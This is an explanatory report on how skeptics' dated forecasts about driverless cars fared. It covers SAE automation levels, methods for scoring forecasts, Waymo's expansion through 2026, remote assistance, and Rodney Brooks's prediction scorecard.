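# Skeptics' Dated Predictions about Driverless Cars and How They Fared

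## Levels of automation, and how a dated prediction is graded

A driverless car is a car that software drives, with nobody on board responsible for the driving. In the 2010s carmakers and technology companies announced dates for such cars, many only a few years off. Ford aimed to bring the technology to market in 2021. Early in 2019 the chief executive of Tesla promised a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) by 2020. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) reported that Tesla had no robotaxis at that point, and that Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint driverless-car venture after spending $3.6 billion.

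From about 2013 on, some roboticists, transportation researchers and critics of AI said publicly that driverless cars would come later than the industry promised, and some of them gave dates. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so many of those predictions can be checked. Checking them is hard because people who forecast "driverless cars" often had different kinds of vehicles in mind, and skeptics tended to make claims that are difficult to prove wrong.

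In this report, a skeptic is anyone who publicly forecast later dates than the industry was giving at the time. An engineer who expected robotaxis in 2026 while companies were promising them for 2020 was a skeptic, even if the engineer liked the technology. A critic who thought the cars were dangerous or pointless but gave no date did not make a prediction that can be graded.

### What counts as driverless

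The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the car industry. It first issued its scale of driving automation in January 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, based on how the work is divided between a person and the software. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the software handles either the steering or the speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the person must still watch the road and remains the driver. At Level 3 the software does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person can stop watching but must take over when the system alerts them.

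At Level 4, no one has that duty. The system does all the driving, and if a computer breaks down or the car is about to leave the conditions it was built for, the system brings the car to a safe stop whether or not anyone responds. Someone in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. This holds only within what engineers call the operational design domain, which is the places, weather, speeds and hours for which the manufacturer designed the system. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

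A Level 5 car has no such domain. It can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could. Conditions that would stop a human driver, such as a white-out or a flooded road, may stop it too. Under SAE's definition, a car able to drive on every road in the United States would still be Level 5 if the law were the only thing keeping it out of Canada.

A system's level alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to build. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep anything unexpected off the track. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Taken literally, a forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" was already true when it was made, so a forecast worth grading has to name a domain as well as a level. SAE also objects to calling a slow taxi that stays inside one city center "full automation."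 A person who cannot drive would need a Level 5 car to make all the trips that drivers make.

A car's level also does not indicate whether a person is in the front seat. Companies test their cars with a safety driver, whose job is to take over or stop the car. SAE assigns levels by what the manufacturer designed the system to do, and holds that no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. A system designed for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a safety driver supervises it. A company can truthfully say it runs Level 4 cars in a city where none of them has ever driven without a safety driver. For grading forecasts, a car with a safety driver does not count as driverless.

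In remote assistance, by contrast, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice when its software meets a situation it cannot handle, and the software keeps driving. In SAE's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. If the remote person steers or brakes in real time, that is remote driving, which SAE does not regard as automation. A Level 4 car can use remote assistance and remain Level 4, though some skeptics have doubted that such a car should be called "driverless".

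### One taxi, several forecasts

Operational design domains can be narrow. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature designed for a particular neighborhood in good weather. Suppose a taxi with nobody at the wheel starts taking paying passengers in 2024, but only in one city and only in dry weather. A prediction that driverless taxis would carry the public by 2025 was right, but a prediction that cars would drive themselves anywhere by then was wrong. If the city is rainy, a prediction that commuters would be able to rely on the taxis by then was wrong too. Among skeptics' predictions, the taxi refutes "no driverless taxis before 2030" but not "no Level 5 before 2030."

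In 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, carried passengers around San Francisco with no one in the driver's seat. Its cars, about 32 in all, ran from about 10:30 at night to 5 in the morning, in good weather, and avoided the most crowded parts of the city. Brooks took three rides in one evening and found them half as fast as those of a human-driven service. Because the service was so limited, two observers could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether driverless taxis had arrived in San Francisco.

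Forecasts tend to run together four events: the first ride with no human driver in the car, a service open to the public in one city, services in many cities, and a large share of all cars on the road being driverless. Separating them clears up much of the confusion. Years can pass between one and the next because the obstacles differ. A single ride needs software that works once on a route the company chose, while a public service has to work every day for strangers who choose their own destinations. Expansion to many cities takes vehicles, money and the consent of local authorities. The driverless share of all cars would climb slowly even if every new car were driverless from tomorrow, since people keep their old cars for many years. "Self-driving cars will be here by 2020" could refer to any of the four events. Brooks was unusually careful to distinguish such stages, and his table of forecasts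 has separate rows for a first restricted taxi service, for ten cities and for fifty.

### Claims that are hard to lose

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from the summer of 2026, Brooks explains the three abbreviations he attaches to his dates. BY 2025 means the event will have happened by that year. NET 2025, for "no earlier than", means it will not happen before that year. NIML stands for "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Other skeptics seldom use the abbreviations, but most dated forecasts fit one of these forms.

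BY 2025 is wrong if the event has not occurred by the end of 2025. NET 2025 is wrong only if the event occurs before 2025, so it is still correct if the event comes in 2060 or never. Events can therefore show that a NET claim was too pessimistic, but not that it was too optimistic. NIML is the extreme case, a NET claim dated 2050, and nobody can confirm one until then. A BY claim can be shown to be too optimistic but not too pessimistic, since it is still correct if the event arrives ten years early. A forecaster can make a prediction that could fail in either direction by naming a window, as Brooks did when he predicted that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 but by 2031.

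Brooks has also seen the weakness in his own NET claims. In 2018 he predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would open no earlier than 2021. None opened, and he marked himself technically correct. A year later he changed the mark to "too optimistic" because nobody seemed to be working on such a lane, as he records in the 2023 scorecard. He made that correction on his own judgment, since the wording of the forecast didn't require it.

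The larger problem is that "not yet" is usually the right answer. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran a large forecasting project for the US intelligence community, reported in *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015) that the status quo had won about 70–30 over change in the tournament's most recent year. In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a futurist who answers every excited press release by denying that anything will change. The futurist ends up with the best record of all, though a rock with the same message carved on it could replace him. A skeptic who says "not yet" about every kind of driverless car will look good for years, even if he knows nothing about cars.

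A correct NET claim is worth very little unless someone else predicted an earlier date. If a company says BY 2020 and a skeptic says NET 2021, one of them will have been proved wrong by the end of 2020.

### Scoring

Counting hits and misses also ignores how sure people were. Forecasts that state probabilities can be graded with better measures. The most intuitive is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Tetlock's illustration is that when a well-calibrated forecaster gives things a 70 percent likelihood, about 70 percent of them occur. Calibration is not enough by itself. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out to Tetlock that a person could give every event that happens a probability of 0.6 and every other event 0.4. Tetlock agreed that somebody who used only those two numbers might be perfectly calibrated and still not be very interesting.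 Good forecasters also assign very different probabilities to the things that happen and the things that don't.

The Brier score rewards both skills. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters were under a temptation to write down whatever would score well rather than what they believed. In its usual modern form, for a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score for one forecast is

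(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. Perfect foresight gives 0, total confidence in the wrong answer gives 1, and saying 50 percent every time gives 0.25. Brier's own version adds up the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out twice as large. Older figures need halving. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, works out that a person who is 80 percent confident and right 80 percent of the time scores 0.32 on Brier's scale, which is 0.16 on the modern one.

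Because the gap is squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.21. If she claims certainty instead, she can expect a worse score of 0.30.

Suppose an enthusiast and a skeptic each give a probability for each of the four events happening by an agreed deadline. Only the first two happen in time.

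| Event by the deadline | Outcome | Enthusiast's p | (p − o)² | Skeptic's p | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless ride | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Public service in one city | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Service in twenty cities | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Half of all cars | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.15 | | 0.12 |

The skeptic wins narrowly, despite leaning the wrong way on public service in one city. Alexander's rock, which stands for a forecast of 0 for every event, scores 0.50. If none of the four events had happened by the deadline, the rock would have scored a perfect 0, the skeptic 0.17 and the enthusiast 0.55. The four questions are also not independent, since service in twenty cities requires service in one. A single surprise can change several outcomes at once, so a small difference in score on a few related questions is weak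 evidence of skill.

The claim "not before 2030" has no p, so the grader has to supply one before using the formula, and the choice affects the result. A skeptic who got nine of ten such claims right would score 0.10 if the grader treated them as certainties, 0.09 at 90 percent confidence, and 0.13 at 70 percent. These differences are small, but they would be enough to reorder two forecasters with similar records. Intelligence agencies have had the same problem with phrases like "very likely", and according to Tetlock, the American agencies had begun attaching numbers to them by 2015. For driverless cars, the fairest approach is probably to assign the same probability to equally firm statements from skeptics and companies, then try other values to see whether the ranking changes.

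Scoring a forecast also requires resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that determine whether it came true. Tetlock's standard is that a question should leave hardly any room for debate about who was right. For a driverless taxi service, the criteria need to specify whether remote assistance is acceptable, whether rides must be open to anyone or can be limited to selected customers, how much of a city the cars must cover, and the day the forecast expires.

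Grading criteria that are left open tend to change. When Brooks forecast that fifty big US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he meant cars that needed no human help. In 2026 he relaxed this to include services in which a remote person can intervene, but still excluded cars with a safety driver in the front. This change worked against him because it made his forecast easier to disprove. In the same post, though, he says he wants credit when something has arrived in a different form from the one promised, and that kind of allowance works in his favor.

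Optimists' predictions can be hard to grade too. Ray Kurzweil is an inventor known for optimistic technology forecasts. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, outside graders found slightly more than a tenth of his predictions impossible to decide, and he did a very poor job of assessing his own record. Most forecasts about driverless cars are too old to be reworded more precisely, so the grader can only read them as a reader would have at the time, and apply that standard to skeptics and optimists alike.

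## What driverless taxis had done by December 2026

By December 2026 driverless taxis carried passengers in more than a dozen American cities but were still a tiny share of the cars on the road. Most of this was the work of Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and is now a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### Phoenix, San Francisco and the end of Cruise

On October 8, 2020, Waymo began letting anyone who downloaded its app hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs southeast of Phoenix. The cars covered about 50 square miles of wide streets in a dry climate. A few selected customers had taken such rides earlier, but October 2020 is still the sensible date for the first public service, unless the person grading the predictions holds, as Brooks originally did, that a car needing remote help is not driverless.

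San Francisco took almost three years more to get beyond Cruise's limited night service. On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour. On October 2, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

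San Francisco still had driverless taxis after Cruise collapsed, because Waymo kept running there throughout. Waymo dropped its waiting list in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. It started service in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June, taking bookings through Uber's app. Fortune (2025) counted five Waymo cities that September, and the same five were open to the public at the end of the year.

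### Invited riders and open service

Waymo opens a city first to its own employees, then to members of the public it picks from a waiting list, and finally to anyone with the app. News reports usually announce a launch at the second step. When Waymo launched in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day in February 2026, only people with an invitation could book, according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026).

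The invited group can be large. Nearly 150,000 people rode in Dallas before the service there opened to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a short company post. That is far more than a demonstration, but a visitor to Dallas that spring would have needed an invitation to ride.

The table gives both dates for the nine areas that Waymo added in 2026. The last two columns come from Bloomberg's breakdown of fleets and service areas at the start of September, reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

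| Area | First invited riders, 2026 | Open to anyone, 2026 | Cars | Square miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | January | April 15 | over 200 | 100 |
| Orlando | February 24 | April 15 | over 50 | 60 |
| Dallas | February 24 | August 4 | 100 | 50 |
| Houston | February 24 | August 20 | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | February 24 | October 14 | dozens | over 60 |
| Nashville | April | June 25 | over 100 | 60 |
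| Denver | September 1 | not by mid-October | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | September 1 | October 14 | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | September 1 | October 14 | dozens | 50 |

Including the five older areas, the total was 14 cities by September 2026. Herger notes that it is 15 if San Jose is counted separately from San Francisco, which is partly why published counts differ.

A useful threshold for forecasts about "many cities" is ten of the 50 largest American cities. Waymo served five of these at the end of 2025 and six once it carried its first riders in Miami in January 2026. Dallas, Houston and San Antonio brought the total to nine on February 24. Orlando does not count because the city proper is not among the 50 largest. Nashville became the tenth in April.

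If only service open to anyone counts, Waymo operated in nine of the 50 largest cities after it opened in Houston in August, and it passed ten on October 14, when it opened in San Antonio and San Diego. If San Jose counts as a separate city, Waymo reached ten earlier, on February 24 counting service for invited riders or on August 20 counting only open service. All of these dates fall in 2026, so the choice of rule can change the verdict only on a forecast that names a month.

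Companies' descriptions of their networks are a poor substitute for this kind of count. On July 8, Waymo described its network as "over 10 cities where anyone can simply download an app" and hail a car. But Dallas, Houston and San Antonio still required an invitation, so the number that day was eight, or nine with San Jose, according to Waymo's own dated announcements.

### Cars, rides and empty miles

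In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars, which each week drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). By May its American fleet had grown to about 4,000, according to federal safety filings cited in Alvarez's *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so about one in 70,000 was a Waymo taxi.

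The service was also spread unevenly across its cities. In September the San Francisco Bay Area had over 1,200 of the cars and Los Angeles over 900, together more than half of the fleet. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each.

The best public figures come from California, where companies must file quarterly data with the Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the filing for July to September 2026. Waymo gave 4.08 million driverless rides in the state that quarter, 3 percent fewer than the quarter before. July and August were weak, at about 288,000 rides a week. September was the busiest month so far, with about 357,000 a week, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

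If Waymo's cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the whole fleet gave somewhat more than 600,000 rides a week in September. This estimate is rough because the fleet figures are minimums and newer cities may be quieter. Dallas Innovates' *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxi Service in Dallas* reported in February that the company's co-chief executive expected one million rides a week by the end of the year. The September estimate would be well short of that.

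Miles grew much faster than rides. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18 percent more than in the second, but 47.9 percent of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand over the summer, or that cars were preparing new territory, but notes that the cause can't be determined from the filing. Miles are useful evidence about whether the software can drive, but rides are a better measure for forecasts about how much the public uses driverless taxis.

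Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers. In September Waymo reported over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and calculated that in five metropolitan areas its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. The analysis is Waymo's own and covers only the places and conditions in which the company chose to operate.

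### Zoox, Tesla and China

Zoox, which Amazon owns, uses a vehicle designed from the start as a taxi, without a steering wheel. It opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, but Fortune reported that riders could travel only between approved stops, including a few casinos and a golf venue. In November 2025 it began offering free rides to invited people in parts of San Francisco. Zoox satisfies a forecast of driverless rides for the public, but a handful of fixed stops is not enough to satisfy a forecast of a taxi that takes people where they ask to go.

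Tesla started charging for rides in Austin in June 2025, but those rides do not count as driverless because an employee supervised the car from the front passenger seat. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the first rides there without a supervisor. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) compares Waymo's latest expansion with Tesla's service area in Houston, which suggests that Tesla's area was about 250 square miles by late October. An area that large can still have few cars in it. Despite its name, the Full Self-Driving feature that Tesla sells to private owners requires constant human supervision, so the many cars that have it do not count as driverless either.

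China had driverless taxis at a comparable scale. Apollo Go, the search company Baidu's service, began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, a year before California allowed round-the-clock paid service in San Francisco. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also carry passengers without drivers in large Chinese cities. These services are relevant to forecasts that driverless taxis would not operate anywhere before a given year, but not to forecasts about American cities alone.

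### Freeways, weather and emergency crews

For years Waymo kept its public rides off freeways. It began offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, and later in Miami and Austin. On May 21, 2026, it halted all freeway rides (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). It did so because of its cars' performance in construction zones, and began gradually resuming the rides at the end of July.

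The second halt came in November, after three Waymo cars entered a stretch of Highway 101 south of San Francisco that was closed for construction. On another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding traffic back. The DMV barred the company from California freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California restriction will last until the company corrects the problems, and there was no sign by early December that it had been lifted. A forecast that requires freeway driving was therefore true for only parts of 2026, which did not include the end of the year.

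Heavy rain has at times stopped service altogether. In May, Waymo paused in Atlanta because of flooding and in Dallas and Houston during severe storms. On November 23 it suspended all rides in the Bay Area ahead of a stormy Thanksgiving week, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. Its cars had stalled in heavy rain there the week before. Human taxi drivers also avoid flooded streets, but Waymo can withdraw all its cars from a region at once, leaving commuters who have given up their own cars to find another way to travel.

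Driverless taxis carrying the public were still largely untested in snow. In October 2025, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions its cars could handle, and described snow as work in progress. Denver was the first Waymo city with regular heavy snow. The winter before the launch there was warm and dry, according to Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, though the company was also collecting data in snowier places. The Denver service took its first riders in September 2026, so by December it had not been through a full winter.

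Fire and police departments have complained about driverless cars since the early days in San Francisco. By August 2023 the city's fire department had logged dozens of incidents that year in which the cars got in the way of its crews, for example by stopping in front of a fire station or driving into an emergency scene. That month a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was responding to a call, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. The highway patrol incident of November 2026 was a similar problem. After three more years and many millions of miles, the software still sometimes failed to interpret an officer's improvised signals, which a person understands without special training.

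### How remote assistance works

When a Waymo car's software cannot resolve something, such as whether a lane is closed, it sends a question to an agent in an operations center. No one watches the cars continuously, so the agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras, then answers the question or proposes a path. The software can use the advice or reject it. A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between the car and a center in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds if the center is abroad. Waymo also has a team, based only in the United States, that deals with emergency crews and the aftermath of collisions.

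Tesla's remote staff can go beyond assistance and drive a car themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla disclosed this to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The companies assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote agents. His office doubts it, and cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car did so because it acted on wrong information from a remote agent.

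Remote staffing that is ample on a normal day can also run short when one event confuses hundreds of cars at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Cars waited in the road for answers and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed the next day.

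How often the cars ask for help on a normal day is harder to establish, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at a time. With 3,000 cars, that is about one agent for every 43 cars, too few for people to be secretly driving the fleet.

The same figures give a rough ceiling on the number of requests. Seventy agents working around the clock supply

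70 × 24 × 7 = 11,760 agent-hours a week.

Spread over four million miles, that is one agent-hour for every 340 miles. If agents were never idle, they could answer at most one request every 5.7 miles if each took one minute, or one every 28 miles if each took five. The true rate could be far lower, because agents may spend much of their time waiting. The staffing figures are therefore equally consistent with a car that needs help several times on a long trip and one that goes weeks without it.

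Waymo reported 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard calculates that this is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or about 4 per 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter. The figure may leave out requests that an agent answered while the car was still moving, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum for how often people help.

At that rate, four million miles a week would produce about 19,600 stops, and 70 agents would have 36 minutes for each one. A question about a blocked lane should not take that long. Either the agents do a lot of work besides handling these stops, or Waymo keeps many of them in reserve for days like December 20.

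## Rodney Brooks's annual scorecard

Rodney Brooks developed his doubts about driverless cars after a career building robots. He joined the MIT faculty in 1984, directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003, and then became founding director of its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He also started several companies, including iRobot, which makes floor-cleaning robots.

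On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks posted on his blog a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be about 95. He had spent the previous months criticizing the excitement about AI, which he wrote was rather easy because nobody held him responsible for being right or wrong. He thought the physicists and entrepreneurs whose predictions he considered wild were not held responsible either. Carmakers, parts suppliers and ride companies had announced dates for Level 4 or Level 5 vehicles, and Brooks (2024) recalled that he had not believed any of them.

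Brooks based his dates on a rule of thumb. If a technology is physically possible but nobody has shown it working in a laboratory, it is a long, long way off. If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off. If some version is already in wide use and the remaining work is mostly refinement, it may come fairly soon, provided people want it. At the start of 2018 driverless cars were at the prototype stage, as they had been since at least 1987, when a German team drove a van 20 kilometers along a public freeway with nobody's hands on the controls. Brooks also expected adoption to be slow even after the engineering was done. His example was IPv6, the replacement for the internet's original addressing system. Engineers had defined it by 1996, but in 2017 it still carried only a small part of most kinds of traffic. He admitted that, by his own rule of thumb, it should have been in universal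 use by about 2010.

Brooks made two remarks in 2018 that affect how to grade his predictions. In the post, he wrote that his milestones for driverless cars were "viable sustainable businesses" rather than demonstrations. When a reader involved with the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether each date meant a 50 percent chance, he replied that he was "100% sure" the events would not happen before his NET dates, the most demanding probability he could have given. Most skeptics give no probability, so graders have to guess one.

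### Green, red and two kinds of blue

Each January Brooks republishes his prediction tables with comments on what has happened. He also colors the dates, using a scheme he set out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020). Green means he was right, red means he was too pessimistic, and blue means he was too optimistic. Lighter blue marks "no earlier than" (NET) dates that arrived before the event had happened, where the event still seems no nearer years later. He gave that color to his prediction about a freeway lane for driverless cars, marking himself down although the prediction's wording didn't require it.

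In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing." He uses it when something that looks just like what he said would take much longer has already happened, but the underlying achievement is not what people had expected (Brooks 2025). Usually this is because people behind the scenes are helping a machine that was supposed to work alone. That difference is sometimes real, and a grader should note it. But the category can apply only to events that arrived earlier than Brooks forecast, which he would otherwise have to color red, and he has no equivalent for events that arrived late.

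One date in Brooks's forecasts has changed since 2018, although *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) repeats his assurance that he had never changed the forecasts, dates or comments he wrote that year. The original post and the scorecards of January 2020 and January 2021 give NET 2022 for the first restricted driverless taxi service. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) and every later table give NET 2021. The change looks like a copying slip, and Brooks had nothing to gain from it because he thought no such service existed by either date.

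The table below gives his forecasts about driverless cars. It leaves out flying cars, electric cars and a few more distant rows. The last column shows how each forecast had fared by early December 2026, based on its 2018 wording. A car that gets remote advice counts as driverless.

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's verdict | Independent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Correct, later "too optimistic" | Right |
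| Such a lane, with cars communicating and driving faster and closer together | NET 2024 | Correct | Right |
| Taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022, later shown as NET 2021 | Correct, and still has not happened | Right; Cruise ran a limited night service in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | NET 2025 | Unlikely before 2050 | Right; Waymo was in three cities at the end of 2024 |
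| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early | Very likely right |
| Package delivery vehicles in small parts of a major US city | NET 2023 | No sign of it a year before the date | Right for a lasting business; trials came earlier |
| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | NET 2023 | "Pretty safe" a year before the date | Probably right |
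| Taxi service in a major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | Looks as if it has happened, but with humans in the loop | Wrong by about seven and a half years |
| Taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | Open | Open |
| Major city closes a sizeable district to human drivers | NET 2027 | Safe, called six months early | Right, barring a surprise this month |
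| The same | BY 2031 | "In grave danger" | Open, probably wrong |

Only one of these forecasts has a BY date, and the green marks mean little where nobody was predicting an earlier date. Brooks himself raised this problem in January 2022, when he asked whether he deserved credit for saying that reserved lanes and self-parking garages would not arrive for a while, since nobody was working on them. He had assumed that others would see those projects as sensible first steps, and he called that assumption hubris.

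The delivery row also needs a caveat. By the end of 2020, the company Nuro said it had tested small delivery vehicles on California roads with nobody aboard and no car following behind. Brooks had specified a lasting business, not a trial, but a grader who ignored that condition could reasonably mark the row as doubtful.

His date for ten cities held up much better. Waymo reached ten of the 50 largest American cities in 2026, about a year after the earliest date Brooks allowed. Many executives had promised driverless cars for 2020 or 2021. Strictly, the event Brooks described still hasn't happened, because he specified taxis that people would drive for the rest of the day, and Waymo's cars aren't used that way. He had taken that idea from Tesla's promise that owners' cars could work as taxis, and wrote in 2025 that he had been "suckered" by the hype.

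The neighborhoods in the NET 2035 row are a harder test than they may look. Brooks lived in Cambridgeport in 2018 and described most of its streets as one lane wide, one-way, and often blocked by delivery trucks. A taxi company that can choose its routes can avoid such streets, but under this forecast it would have to serve all of them.

### Why he did not count Phoenix

Waymo's public launch near Phoenix in October 2020 was the first serious challenge to Brooks's predictions. It came more than a year before the date he had originally given for a restricted driverless taxi service.

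Brooks had already written in January 2019 that a truly driverless service meant "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely." A year later he wrote that Waymo's service in the suburb of Chandler, then limited to riders the company had approved, did not qualify. His reasons were that Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the country, the cars stopped running when it rained, and a remote employee monitored every ride.

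The October 2020 launch removed one objection, since anyone could now ride. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, still refused to count it, commenting "No, not, no" in the table. He relied mainly on Waymo's remote overseers. He complained that the company would not say whether one person looked after more than one car, although he had written a year earlier that one person could. He also listed questions for reporters to ask before calling any car driverless, including whether a remote person could set a waypoint to free a stuck car. Setting a waypoint is remote assistance rather than remote driving, so by January 2021 his standard was stricter than the one he had written in 2019.

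Brooks's verdict was right, but for the reason he had given the year before. The forecast was about a major American city, and a group of suburbs is not one. Chandler would count toward his prediction about 50 of the 100 biggest cities, where the threshold is lower. If the whole Phoenix area counts as a major city, the forecast was wrong by about 15 months under the original date, or by less than three months under the altered one.

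Cruise's night service in San Francisco was much closer to what Brooks had described, and it carried passengers in 2022, the first year his original date allowed. After his first three rides that year, Brooks was positive about the experience but did not expect to give up Uber for it, even though the rides were free, because the service area left out many of the restaurants, museums and hotels he went to. His forecast was right and close whether the event is dated to 2022 or, if free rides do not count as a business, to August 2023 at the latest, when California let Cruise and Waymo charge at any hour.

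Brooks doesn't claim that success, because since January 2024 he has held that the event never took place. He took about three dozen more Cruise rides in 2023, the last half of them in the company's regular taxi service (Brooks, 2023, *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III*). That November the *New York Times* reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's chief executive answered that the cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time, and that many requests resolved themselves before anyone looked at them. Brooks wrote that he was embarrassed to have been fooled. He ruled, in capitals, that the service was not driverless, and he assumed the same of Waymo until it said otherwise.

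His surprise is a little hard to reconcile with his 2021 scorecard, where he pointed out that a remote employee monitored every Cruise test car in San Francisco. He may have assumed the company stopped this monitoring when it opened to the public.

### No Tesla taxis

Brooks made his clearest forecast about driverless cars in a 2019 tweet, prompted by Elon Musk's promise of a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. He proposed a count on December 31, 2020, and predicted that it would be zero.

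In a blog post that May, Brooks said he would count a car only if it had no human safety driver, carried paying members of the public to destinations they chose, and drove on regular streets among unrestricted human-driven cars. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies and an enthusiast for the technology, replied that if a million Tesla robotaxis were working in 2020 he would eat them, and suggested that Brooks eat half. Brooks accepted. In Brooks's later retellings, the two had agreed to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020, even if there were fewer than a million.

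There were none to eat, that year or the next.

This forecast has nearly everything the scorecard's rows lack. It names a company, a day and a number, its conditions are easy to check, and Musk had publicly said the opposite. A single qualifying car would have proved Brooks wrong. The forecast was not especially difficult to make, since by Brooks's account no company anywhere was then running cars on public roads without a safety person aboard. But plenty of people took Musk's date seriously, and Brooks could have made a safer prediction, such as "far fewer than a million."

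In the comments below the post, a reader cited an industry executive who expected tens of thousands of automated vehicles around 2020 or 2021. Brooks replied that the world would not go from zero cars without safety drivers to tens of thousands in that time. He was right by a wide margin, as Waymo's American fleet was still only about 4,000 in May 2026.

### The taxi that came eight years early

In 2018 Brooks distinguished two kinds of taxi service. The easier kind would use marked stops, like a bus. The harder kind, which he predicted no earlier than 2032, would serve "arbitrary pick and drop off locations, even in a restricted geographical area." He commented beside this prediction, "This is what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today."

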